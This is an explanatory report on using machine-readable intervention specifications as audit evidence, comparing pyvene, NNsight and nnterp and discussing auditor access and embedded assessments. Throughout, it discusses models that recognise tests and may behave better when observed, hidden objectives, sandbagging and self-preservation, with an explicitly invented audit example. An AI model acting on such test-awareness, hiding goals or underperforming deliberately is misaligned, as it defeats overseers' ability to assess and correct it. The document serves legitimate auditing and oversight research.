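# Intervention Specifications as Evidence in AI Model Audits

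## What is an intervention specification, and what would admitting it mean?

An intervention specification is a machine-readable description of a deliberate change to the inside of a neural network, complete enough for software to carry the change out. The change, called an intervention, might switch off one component of the network or add a list of numbers to the values it computes partway through its work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, intervene to see how the output changes. For a long time they wrote each intervention as program code for a single project. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) presented *pyvene*, a software library in which a researcher writes the intervention as a short list of settings that a colleague can load and run.

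Such files now matter outside the laboratory because third-party audits, in which an independent body assesses a developer's claims or systems, mostly test behaviour by sending inputs and reading outputs. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behaviour cannot settle whether a model has a hidden objective, since a model that conceals the objective during testing produces the same outputs as a model that never had one. They want auditors to add evidence from inside the model. Auditors would have to submit that evidence to a regulator or court in some agreed form, and the intervention specification is a candidate.

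### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. Training fixes the network's weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes anew for each input.

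Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the architecture in terms of a residual stream, a running state that each layer reads from and adds to. The stream does no processing of its own. At any depth it is simply a sum:

state after layer *n* = original token vector + everything that layers 1 to *n* have added

The residual stream ranges from hundreds of numbers wide in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a researcher can add a vector too, and later layers will process it with the rest of the sum. The vector stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

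The individual numbers in the stream have no fixed meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions (particular combinations of many numbers) associated with a concept such as "this statement is true" or "this is a test".

### Ablation, patching, steering and probes

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher replaces its activations with zeros, their average over many inputs, or values from an unrelated input, and checks whether the behaviour persists.

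Activation patching replaces activations from one input with those from another. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the model processes "The capital of Spain is" while a few of its activations come from a run on "The capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Madrid towards Rome, those activations carry information about the country. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the usual score for a component *k* as a difference:

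Δ(*k*) = *F*(model with *k* patched) − *F*(model unpatched)

Here *F* measures the output, for instance how strongly the model prefers the right next word to a wrong one.

The choice between these two techniques can change the answer. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that earlier work had credited with supplying the right name in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Patching the heads one at a time produced the three largest drops in the model's preference for the right name, but replacing all three with their averages barely changed the preference score, from 3.484 to 3.520. A report that the auditor "disabled the heads" would fit both experiments, which is one practical reason to want an exact specification.

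Steering adds or subtracts a vector in the model's activations to shift its behaviour. The vector is often the difference between the average activations over two contrasting sets of inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues computed one from true and false statements in the model LLaMA-2-13B. Adding it while the model read false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's scores for false and true statements. The vector's strength matters a good deal. When they added a vector associated with California to a smaller model at a very high strength, all four test outputs collapsed into repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento". Steering can also be combined with patching. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of how models process positive and negative sentiment, uses patching to find the layer that matters most and then takes its steering vectors from that layer.

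A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations without changing them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that simple probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could tell test prompts from prompts typical of real use. The distinction is therefore present in the model's activations, but this doesn't show whether the model acts on it. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read gender from a model choosing between "he" and "she", and the probes scored 100% at almost every location. With interventions trained for the same purpose, they found far fewer locations where changing the activations changed the pronoun.

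### An invented audit

One example will serve throughout, and all of its numbers are invented. An auditor suspects that a model behaves well partly because it recognises tests. The auditor has white-box access, meaning access to the weights and activations as well as to inputs and outputs, and finds a direction *v* that is strong when the model processes obvious tests and weak when it processes ordinary requests. The auditor then runs 500 scenarios, each of which gives the model an opportunity for misconduct, such as falsifying a log. With the model untouched, misconduct occurs in 10 scenarios (2%). Next the auditor runs the same 500 scenarios while software alters the residual stream at layer 20:

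new state = old state − α*v*

where α is a fixed strength. Misconduct now occurs in 45 scenarios (9%). If the scenarios are independent of one another, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than once in a hundred thousand attempts, so luck is a poor explanation.

In an ordinary written report, the auditor might describe all this as "we suppressed the model's awareness of being tested". That sentence could refer to at least two different operations. One is subtracting a fixed amount of *v*, which can overshoot and push the model towards the opposite state, something like "this is definitely real". Another is projecting *v* out, which removes exactly as much of the direction as the stream contains at that moment. A specification has to identify which operation is meant.

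Developers have run real experiments of this kind, with less clear-cut results. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes suppressing several such directions. The model consistently mentioned being tested less often, but its misconduct rose for only some of the directions, and even in the most effective experiments it stayed below the rate of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing test awareness in two models did not increase self-preservation. Steering one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, towards awareness cut its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%. The invented jump from 2% to 9% is therefore plausible, though not the expected outcome.

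Not all white-box evidence comes from interventions. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions, and found cases in which the model apparently took a scenario for a test without mentioning it. Anthropic changed nothing inside the model to find these cases, so there was no intervention to specify.

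### Specification, run, result and claim

People who speak of "the evidence" from an experiment like the auditor's may have any of four things in mind.

| | In the example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Subtract α*v* from the residual stream at layer 20, at every token | It omits a setting, such as the value of α |
| Record of the run | On a certain date, certain software applied that change to a certain copy of the model over 500 scenarios | The software ran on a different version of the model, or the run never took place |
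| Result | 45 cases of misconduct with the change, 10 without | The grader counted harmless conduct as misconduct |
| Claim | The model behaves better when it recognises a test | The vector altered something other than test recognition |

Existing file formats describe the first row, and sometimes only part of it. In the library by Wu and colleagues, the settings name the layer, the component and the type of intervention, but the researcher typically supplies the token positions and replacement values only when running the model. The software by Bayat Makou and colleagues goes somewhat further. It keeps each step's settings separate from its output and can save certain kinds of output to disk. A saved output is a result record, which belongs to the third row, and an auditor could have one without a reliable account of the run that produced it.

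The widest gap is between the last two rows. *SteerCheck* (2026) points out that a change in behaviour after steering does not show what caused it. The vector may have acted on the intended concept, but it may also have disrupted the model generally, carried an artefact of how the researcher built it, or made the model more inclined to oppose the user. Anthropic similarly worried that a vector in its Sonnet 4.5 experiments might mix test recognition with ethical behaviour, so that subtracting it would remove some of both. It thought this unlikely given how it had chosen the vectors, but could not rule it out.

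*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary discussing a similar experiment on a later model, offers another reading. Asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots attempts at misuse. The model would then ask the same question in real use, and the safeguard would still work there, so the auditor's 9% would be weak evidence of how the model behaves with real users. The specification, the flawless run and the 45 cases are compatible with all of these readings.

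### Three meanings of "admissible"

Evidence is admissible when a forum's rules allow it to be considered. Admissible evidence can still be false or inconclusive, and the forums discussed here use different tests for admitting it.

In court, a judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the judge or jury deciding the facts may consider it at all.

An auditor has no such gatekeeper. Before basing a conclusion on evidence, the auditor has to decide whether it is sufficient and appropriate, which roughly means that there is enough of it and that it is relevant and dependable. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) applies this standard to evidence from inside models and observes that access to a model's internals does not by itself provide usable evidence. An auditor may have every activation from the 500 scenarios and still have nothing that a reader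 of the audit report could check. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes a simpler test, that two auditors should reach the same conclusion. It finds that one kind of interpretability evidence, which traces a behaviour to a particular set of components, does not currently meet this test.

A regulator or a safety-case reviewer asks whether the evidence supports a stated claim. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) For example, METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), an independent review of Anthropic's argument about one of its models, lists the developer's claims separately from the evidence METR had to work with. One of those claims is that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. For such a reviewer, the auditor's experiment is admissible if it bears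 on one of the claims and the reviewer can follow the steps from the experiment to that claim.

One forum may accept an item of evidence that another rejects. Seth and Sankarapu note that a company may satisfy the letter of a statute by attesting to something that no independent party can verify. They call a safety claim fragile if an outsider cannot reproducibly check it, or if the evidence does not support the inference drawn from it. A fragile claim may still be true, and a regulator could lawfully accept one that a careful auditor would decline to sign.

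The law of evidence distinguishes admissibility from weight, which is how far the evidence should move the person deciding. A judge might let a jury hear about the 45 cases, and the jury might then discount them because the auditor tried only one vector. The distinction is useful outside law too, but it is less sharp in auditing because "sufficient" is already partly a question of weight.

Evidence is authentic if it is what the person presenting it says it is, such as the file the auditor ran, unaltered since. It is reliable if the method behind it tends to give correct answers. A digital fingerprint of the file can help show that the file is authentic, but not that the method is reliable. Perfect custody of the files would not have prevented the problem Lan and colleagues describe, in which two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network.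 A third study then showed that each was partly correct and that their methods had made them incomparable.

The strict question is whether a specification could be evidence by itself or only as part of a package with a record of the run, the results and an argument for the claim. The auditor's file alone shows that somebody described a subtraction at layer 20. It could support a few modest claims, such as what the auditor planned to do, provided the auditor deposited it with someone else beforehand. It would also let a second auditor with the same model and scenarios repeat the experiment. Any claim about how the model behaves requires the whole package, and someone has to vouch for each part.

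## What do existing formats record?

The formats that come closest to an intervention specification are by-products of research software. Their designers wanted colleagues to reuse experiments. A colleague can ask about anything the file leaves out, but a regulator who opens it five years later may have nobody to ask. Today, the auditor in the invented example would probably write the experiment with pyvene or NNsight, two libraries that work on models built in PyTorch, a programming framework for neural networks.

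### pyvene: some settings in the file, others at the call

Wu and colleagues call pyvene's list of named settings the configuration. Their first example runs GPT-2 on the prompt "The capital of Spain is" and sets three numbers to zero in the output of an MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. To run the example, the researcher supplies seven things at two different times.

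| Setting | Value in the example | When the researcher supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 0 | In the configuration |
| Component | MLP output | In the configuration |
| Intervention type | Plain replacement | In the configuration |
| Input text | "The capital of Spain is" | When running the model |
| Token position | 3 | When running the model |
| Which numbers to change | 10, 11 and 12 | When running the model |
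| Replacement values | Zeros | When running the model |

The configuration alone specifies only that something in the MLP output of layer 0 should be replaced. It can include a constant replacement value, but the file saved from this example probably lacks the zeros, the position and the choice of numbers, so repeating the experiment also requires the calling code.

Even a recorded value can be ambiguous. A comment in the example describes position 3 as the third token, which would be "of". But the software counts from zero, so position 3 is the fourth token, "Spain", and Wu and colleagues count it that way in a later example. This mistake is harmless in a tutorial, but in an audit it would mean that the written report and the file describe different experiments.

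Another pyvene example adds random noise to the first four tokens of a sentence and generates the noise when the code runs. Repeating that run exactly requires either the noise or the seed, the starting number from which software generates random values. Researchers can also define new types of intervention in pyvene. One multiplies activations by 0.3, but the 0.3 is in the Python code that defines the type, and the settings contain only the type's name. An auditor who defined a "subtract α*v*" type in the same way could publish a configuration without α.

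The component setting is usually a generic name such as "mlp_output". It can also be a full path into a particular model, as in pyvene's *NDIF Integration*, where the component is "transformer.h[10].attn.attn_dropout.input". The full path is more exact, but a different model may have no module at that path.

### NNsight's intervention graph

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a more complete description of an experiment because it addresses a different practical problem. Many researchers cannot afford to run the largest open models, so the paper presents a library for writing experiments (NNsight) and a shared service that runs them (the National Deep Inference Fabric, or NDIF). The researcher's computer has to send each experiment in a form the service can execute, and the paper defines that form mathematically.

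They begin with the model's own computation graph:

C = (V, A, E)

V is a set of values, A is a set of operations, and E is a set of arrows, each running from a value to an operation or from an operation to a value. Each operation produces one value, which can feed several later operations, and the arrows never form a loop.

An intervention adds a second, usually much smaller graph C′ = (V′, A′, E′), which contains the researcher's own calculation, together with two sets of connections:

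I = {C′, G, S}, where G ⊆ V × A′ and S ⊆ V′ × A

The members of G are getters, each of which carries a value from the model into an operation in the researcher's graph. The members of S are setters, each of which carries a value from that graph back into an operation in the model.

In the hypothetical audit, one getter would pass the residual stream after layer 20 from the model to C′. Inside C′, one operation would multiply *v* by α and another would subtract the product from the stream. One setter would then pass the result to layer 21 in place of layer 20's original output.

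The combined graph must not contain a loop either. Formally, no path may lead from an operation that a setter feeds to a value that a getter reads, or from a setter's value back to the operation that a getter feeds. For example, an auditor cannot change layer 20 by an amount that depends on layer 30 in a single run, because layer 30's value depends on layer 20. The auditor would have to run the model once to obtain layer 30's value and again to use it.

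Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues stored the graph as JSON, a plain-text format for labelled and nested data. Their example sets three numbers in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to 10 at the last token of "The truth is the", which changes the model's continuation from something like "truth" to something like "lie". The graph would have to include the module, the token position, the three indices and the value 10. A pyvene user might supply all but the module only when calling the model.

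In a graph of this kind, every place where the experiment changed the model is a setter. A reviewer can therefore confirm, for example, that the auditor changed only layer 20 by listing the setters, and a short program could do the same for thousands of files. The operations also come from a known set, since NNsight covered PyTorch's 217 basic operations on arrays of numbers. However, the definition covers only the calculation, so nothing in I identifies the exact weights, the random seed or the version of PyTorch.

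### From a graph to Python code

NNsight has since moved away from this design. According to its April 2026 guide for AI coding agents, the library extracts the researcher's Python code, compiles it, and runs it alongside the model. When the code reads a layer's output, it pauses until the model has computed that output. The rule against loops has become a rule about order, so code that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 gets stuck, because the model has already passed layer 2.

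According to the developers' notes, the library's requests to the remote service also take the form of code. In notes on the January release 0.5.16, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) describes a new function that packages the researcher's local Python modules and sends them with the request, using cloudpickle, a tool for transporting Python functions and objects. According to an automated review attached to the same release, source code had replaced bytecode, the compiled form of a Python program, so that a computer running Python 3.10 could send work to a server running 3.11. On this account, at least one newer format had already replaced the JSON graph by then.

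The evidence for the current version is less direct. According to NNsight's package listing for 0.8.4, from November 2026, users write "ordinary Python" and add a single setting, remote=True, to run the same code on NDIF. The listing doesn't specify how the code is sent. Given the January notes, captured Python is by far the most likely format, but a lawyer who needs the exact format of an exhibit would have to ask the developers.

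The change makes some experiments easier to write. *OrigaMI* (2026), which describes a system for running interpretability tools on deployed models, gives conditional steering as an example. The software compares an activation at one layer with a reference vector and, if the two match, adds a vector at a later layer to encourage refusal. In Python this takes an ordinary "if" statement. An auditor could similarly subtract *v* only when the model seemed to recognise a test.

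That freedom makes the reviewer's job harder. If an intervention is conditional, a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether the change ever happened. The condition might hold in all 500 scenarios or in none, and the reviewer would need a record of the run to find out which. Code may also contain steps that never execute. According to the April guide, if a researcher loops over every generated token without fixing the number in advance, NNsight skips everything written after the loop in that block and issues only a warning. A reviewer could see a correctly written final measurement in the auditor's script and not realise that the software never took it.

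Identifying which code might run is harder still in larger collections. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examined 128,487 Python files from public model repositories. The researchers had to trace which functions could call which others to find the files that might run when a user loaded a model and allowed its custom code. They found 67,009 such files, a little over half. An auditor's experiment would be far smaller, but the same difficulty arises when it relies on helper functions in other files. The January release addressed this by sending local modules too.

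Arbitrary code is also a security risk. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrasted their graph with Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that let researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. They considered this unsafe when several users share one copy of a model. A developer would have the same concern about letting outside auditors run code next to its weights, and would find it easier to approve a list of permitted operations.

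The difference between data and code is a matter of degree. pyvene's settings refer to Python classes, and the meaning of an operation in NNsight's old graph depended on PyTorch. Source code is also better to archive than bytecode, because people can read it and it is less closely tied to one version of Python. Still, a future reader could reconstruct most of an experiment from a graph with a published definition without the original library, but would need the right version of that library for a Python script.

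### The same code under different versions

In NNsight's own documents, what `output[0]` selects depends on the version. In the April 2026 guide, a layer of GPT-2 returns a tuple (a group of items), and `output[0]` selects the first item, which is the residual stream for all the prompts the model is processing together. In the November listing, the same layer returns the residual stream directly, so `output[0]` selects the stream for the first prompt only.

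Suppose the audited model changed in the same way, and a second auditor reruns the 500 scenarios in batches of 50 with newer software. The old code still subtracts α*v* from `output[0]` without raising an error, but it now alters only one scenario in each batch, or 10 of the 500. At the invented rates, the second auditor should expect about 11 cases of misconduct where the first found 45, and would probably conclude that the original finding was false. Testing the code on a single prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, because in a batch of one the code has the same effect with the old and new software.

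Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that version 4.54 of Transformers, the Hugging Face library that supplies the code for many open models, made the same change to the layers of Llama and Qwen models, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

NNsight itself also changes quickly. NNsight's *Releases* (2026) lists ten versions published between late September 2025 and mid-January 2026. One of them introduced a switch that controls whether code for one prompt can use a value computed for another, so a script may work with the switch on and fail with it off. An auditor would at least notice that failure. The next version fixed a bug that overwrote attention masks, which mark the positions a model should ignore, when the library processed prompts in batches. Batched experiments run before the fix may contain slightly wrong activations with no sign of a fault.

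### Common names and automatic tests in nnterp

Dumas wrote nnterp, a thin wrapper around NNsight, partly to deal with such changes. Its first contribution is a common set of names for more than 50 model variants. The list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama, but in nnterp it is `layers` for both. Likewise, `layers_output[5]` always refers to the residual stream after the layer with index 5, whether or not the underlying code returns a tuple. The original names remain available, so an auditor could record both.

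The alternative is to rewrite each model in a uniform style, as the TransformerLens library does. Dumas points out that a rewritten model may differ subtly from the original. This matters more in an audit than in most research, because the audit's claim is about the deployed model. A specification should therefore state whether the auditor used the original model or a rewritten one.

nnterp's second contribution is a set of four tests that run automatically when a researcher loads a model. They check that

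1. each module's output has the expected shape,
2. attention probabilities, which describe how a token divides its attention among the others, sum to 1,
3. interventions affect the model's output, and
4. skipping layers preserves causality.

These tests caught the Transformers 4.54 problem on the day of its release, but Dumas calls them "sanity checks rather than formal correctness guarantees". The third test, for example, would detect an intervention that did nothing, but it could not show that a vector had changed the concept the auditor had in mind or that the auditor had chosen a sensible strength. A list of passed tests would still be worth including in an evidence file, because it would rule out some common implementation mistakes and take almost no effort.

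### What happens when the fields are optional

Formats for behavioural tests give some indication of how people fill in such records. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that gathers published test results and reports what is missing from each. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

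One study defined a minimal set of fields needed to rerun a test. For an ordinary benchmark, these are the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, and the maximum length of the answer. For agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through a task in many steps, the set also includes the testing software and the evaluation's plan and limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required field. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. All the agentic results lacked both the plan and the limits.

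These figures cover only what was published. An evaluator may have recorded the temperature without publishing it, and part of the collection comes from leaderboards, which tend to show little besides scores. But the minimal set is lenient. It omits the random seed, the hardware, and whether the software gives the same output on repeated runs, so a result with no missing fields might still be impossible to reproduce exactly.

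Reuel and colleagues compared a developer's report with a third party's for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, third parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic rerun fields and developers 0.0%. In 94 of the 181 cases with results from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. Without the settings, a reader can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from different ways of running the test.

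Every result in the public record had a score and a score type, but none had a link to a preregistration, the plan that an evaluator deposits before seeing any results. Evaluation Cards accept partial entries by design, because Reuel and colleagues expected that people wouldn't use demanding forms. An intervention specification can't omit α, however, since software cannot subtract α*v* without a value for it. Other settings, such as the seed, have defaults or are chosen by the software, so the experiment runs even if nobody records them, and the public record suggests that most people don't.

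### The invented audit as a record

A fuller record of the auditor's experiment needs at least eleven fields. Two are hashes, short codes that software computes from a file and that change if the file changes. In the table below, "at the call" means the researcher normally supplies the item only when running the model, and "if written" means a script contains the item only if the script's author typed it in. The auditor's values are invented examples.

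| Field | Auditor's value | pyvene configuration | NNsight graph (2024) | NNsight script (2026) | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hash | 7c1e…04 | No | No | No | No |
| Module path | Layer 20, output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Token positions | All, in prompt and answer | At the call | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operation | Subtract α*v* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vector hash | b92d…e1 | No | No | No | No |
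| Strength | α = 6 | At the call | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prompts | 500 scenarios | At the call | Sent alongside | Yes | Benchmark name |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 2,000 tokens | At the call | No | If written | Yes, but usually blank |
| Random seed | 41 | No | No | If written | No |
| Precision | 16-bit | No | No | If written | No |
| Software versions | NNsight 0.8.4, with PyTorch and Transformers versions | No | No | Separate command | Testing software, for agentic tests |

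No single column is complete, and all four combined would still lack the two hashes. The formats usually identify a model by name instead of by hash, which is weaker. According to NNsight's release notes, its status functions treat a model with no stated revision as "main", the conventional label for the current version. Both the name and the label can stay the same when the developer updates the weights. The formats can store the vector's numbers, which is enough to repeat the experiment, but without a hash a reader has no quick way to confirm that two files contain the same *v*.

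Several of the other gaps would be easy to close. During a run, the software already has the precision (how many binary digits it uses for each number) and can look up its own version and those of the libraries it relies on. NNsight's January release added a command that lists the Python and package versions on the researcher's computer next to those on the server. A library could write all of this into the file automatically, which would probably be more reliable than manual entry, given the figures from Evaluation Cards.

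With all eleven fields, a second auditor could run the same experiment but might not get exactly 45 cases. At a temperature of 0.7, the model samples its words partly at random, and even with the same seed, small rounding differences between processors can change one word and then the rest of the answer. A rerun that found 43 or 48 cases would support the first auditor's result, while one that found 11 would suggest a fault in the record or in one of the runs, perhaps of the `output[0]` kind.

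The eleven fields also do not record how the misconduct cases were counted. A person or another model had to read 500 answers and decide which contained misconduct. Unlike the intervention formats, Evaluation Cards have fields for the metric and for the configuration of any language model used as a judge. The auditor would need to attach the same information to the result record, because a stricter grader could reduce the count from 45 to 30 with no change to the specification.

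## What evidence do audits and safety cases accept now?

Researchers and developers already publish findings from experiments that change a model's activations. Outside auditors seldom get enough access to make such changes themselves, and the main laws on advanced AI do not require them to.

### An auditing game and a system card

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an auditing game in which one team trained a model to pursue a particular objective and other teams, who did not know the objective, tried to discover it. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team that had no access to the data. They add that the better-equipped teams had unusually favourable access to the model's weights, its activations and special datasets.

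The game is good evidence that deep access helps auditors, but weaker evidence that the tools themselves help, because the teams had different data as well as different tools. The organisers also knew the answer, so they could mark each team right or wrong. In a real audit, an auditor who finds no hidden objective cannot look up whether there was one.

Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 come closer to a real audit. Before the model's release, the external evaluator Apollo Research tested it and found low rates of deception. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that this was partly because the model was aware of being tested. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that Apollo had less than a week with the model. Only Anthropic, as the developer, was in a position to investigate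 Apollo's doubt by suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested.

About a dozen pages of the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, cover this work. Hua, a researcher working on a similar project, describes two sources for the directions that Anthropic suppressed. Some came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions in the hope that each matches one concept. Others came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that presented a scenario as fiction and one that presented it as real. According to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, a direction for "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. Such directions were also active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Anthropic measured the effect of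 suppression on scripted scenarios of this kind and on longer conversations. The results, described earlier, were mixed.

The card describes roughly how Anthropic chose its directions and where it tested them. Nobody outside the company could have rerun the experiment, even with a complete specification, because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. The finding is still somewhat credible because a developer has little reason to invent a result that makes its own model look worse.

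In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic adds that this awareness has so far had "only modest behavioral effects". To rely on that claim, a regulator would need to know which experiments support it and how strong any interventions were.

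### How much access auditors get

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a developer. Higher levels require more access and time, and rely less on what the company says. The third column below applies the levels to the invented audit.

| Level | Access to the model | Could the auditor suppress *v*? | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
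|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box, plus written reasoning and next-token scores | No | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box, with the option of removing safeguards | Only if the developer lets the auditor change activations | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | White-box, for all the developer's models | Yes | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | White-box, plus tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Yes | Possibly late 2027 |

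An AAL-1 audit typically lasts a few weeks and might cost $300,000 to $600,000, although Brundage and colleagues stress that their estimates are very uncertain. It can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, but not deliberate concealment by the company. At AAL-2, the auditor spends months, reruns a sample of the developer's own tests, and checks that the audited model is the one the developer has deployed. The auditor also looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and may use the model's internals to do so. AAL-2 still depends on the company not actively deceiving the auditor. AAL-3 removes most of the need to trust the company and costs several million dollars a year.

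An auditor with two weeks of white-box access could run the suppression experiment but would still fall far short of AAL-3, which also requires years of monitoring and the authority to examine any system or decision. The experiment would provide some evidence about one model on 500 scenarios, but none about whether the developer was secretly training another model.

The entry for AAL-2 is conditional because people use "grey-box" in different ways. Seth and Sankarapu include activations in it. Charnock and colleagues mention activations in their general definition of grey-box access, but they put full access to activations only in the highest of their own three levels:

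- AL1 provides black-box access and minimal information about the model.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning (further training of the model on the evaluator's data), control over how the model samples its words, and the probabilities of those words.
- AL3 adds activations and gradients, which measure how small changes inside the network would affect its output.

A contract for "grey-box access" might therefore leave the auditor unable to run the experiment. Both sets of levels also fail to separate permission to read activations, which is all a probe needs, from permission to change them, which subtracting α*v* requires. An auditor negotiating access would do well to ask for both by name.

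Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. They suggest that developers could provide some of this access through an interface that runs an evaluator's analysis without handing over the weights. NDIF serves researchers in essentially this way, and an auditor could submit an intervention specification the same way.

### Embedded assessors and what they may publish

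In the autumn of 2026, two developers began letting assessors work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this practice. Tests of a finished model come too late for some risks, since a misaligned model might have acted inside the company before its release. A model's awareness of being tested also makes the results harder to trust.

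On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the evaluators see the material instead and publish their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), it cannot veto the conclusions.

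Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how these terms work in practice. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

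By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was an October review conducted under older terms. Those terms let Anthropic veto the whole review, yet it redacted nothing, probably because the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. METR's embedded team saw much more that Anthropic wanted to keep private. More access does not always lead to more redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning. Apart from exceptions that METR marked, the developers redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

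Redaction is a particular problem for intervention specifications because a complete one consists largely of details that developers protect. For example, the length of the vector *v* equals the width of the residual stream, and Charnock and colleagues list such dimensions among the secrets an evaluator could expose. The auditor might have to publish only a hash of the specification and give the full file to a regulator. If the file were later released, readers could use the hash to confirm that it was the original, but until then they could not see what the auditor had done.

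OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company had already published principles for outside assessors in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, under one of these principles, OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

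Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one agreement. Transluce's staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. They can use a handful of models, read the models' raw reasoning, and examine transcripts and safety-case documents. OpenAI decides on any request for further access, and Transluce will disclose what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings.

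Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. In the invented audit, this rule would matter if the auditor had only an engineer's word that the model with hash 7c1e…04 was the one customers used.

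Goodfire is the only one of the four assessors that OpenAI has brought in specifically to analyse model internals. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz remarks that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The published terms for the other three mention checkpoints (saved versions of a model), transcripts and written reasoning, but not activations. So the assessor best placed to run an experiment like the invented one is working mainly for the developer. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

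### What the law asks for

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The article neither mentions nor excludes activations or interventions, and a provider could reasonably argue that they belong to the state of the art.

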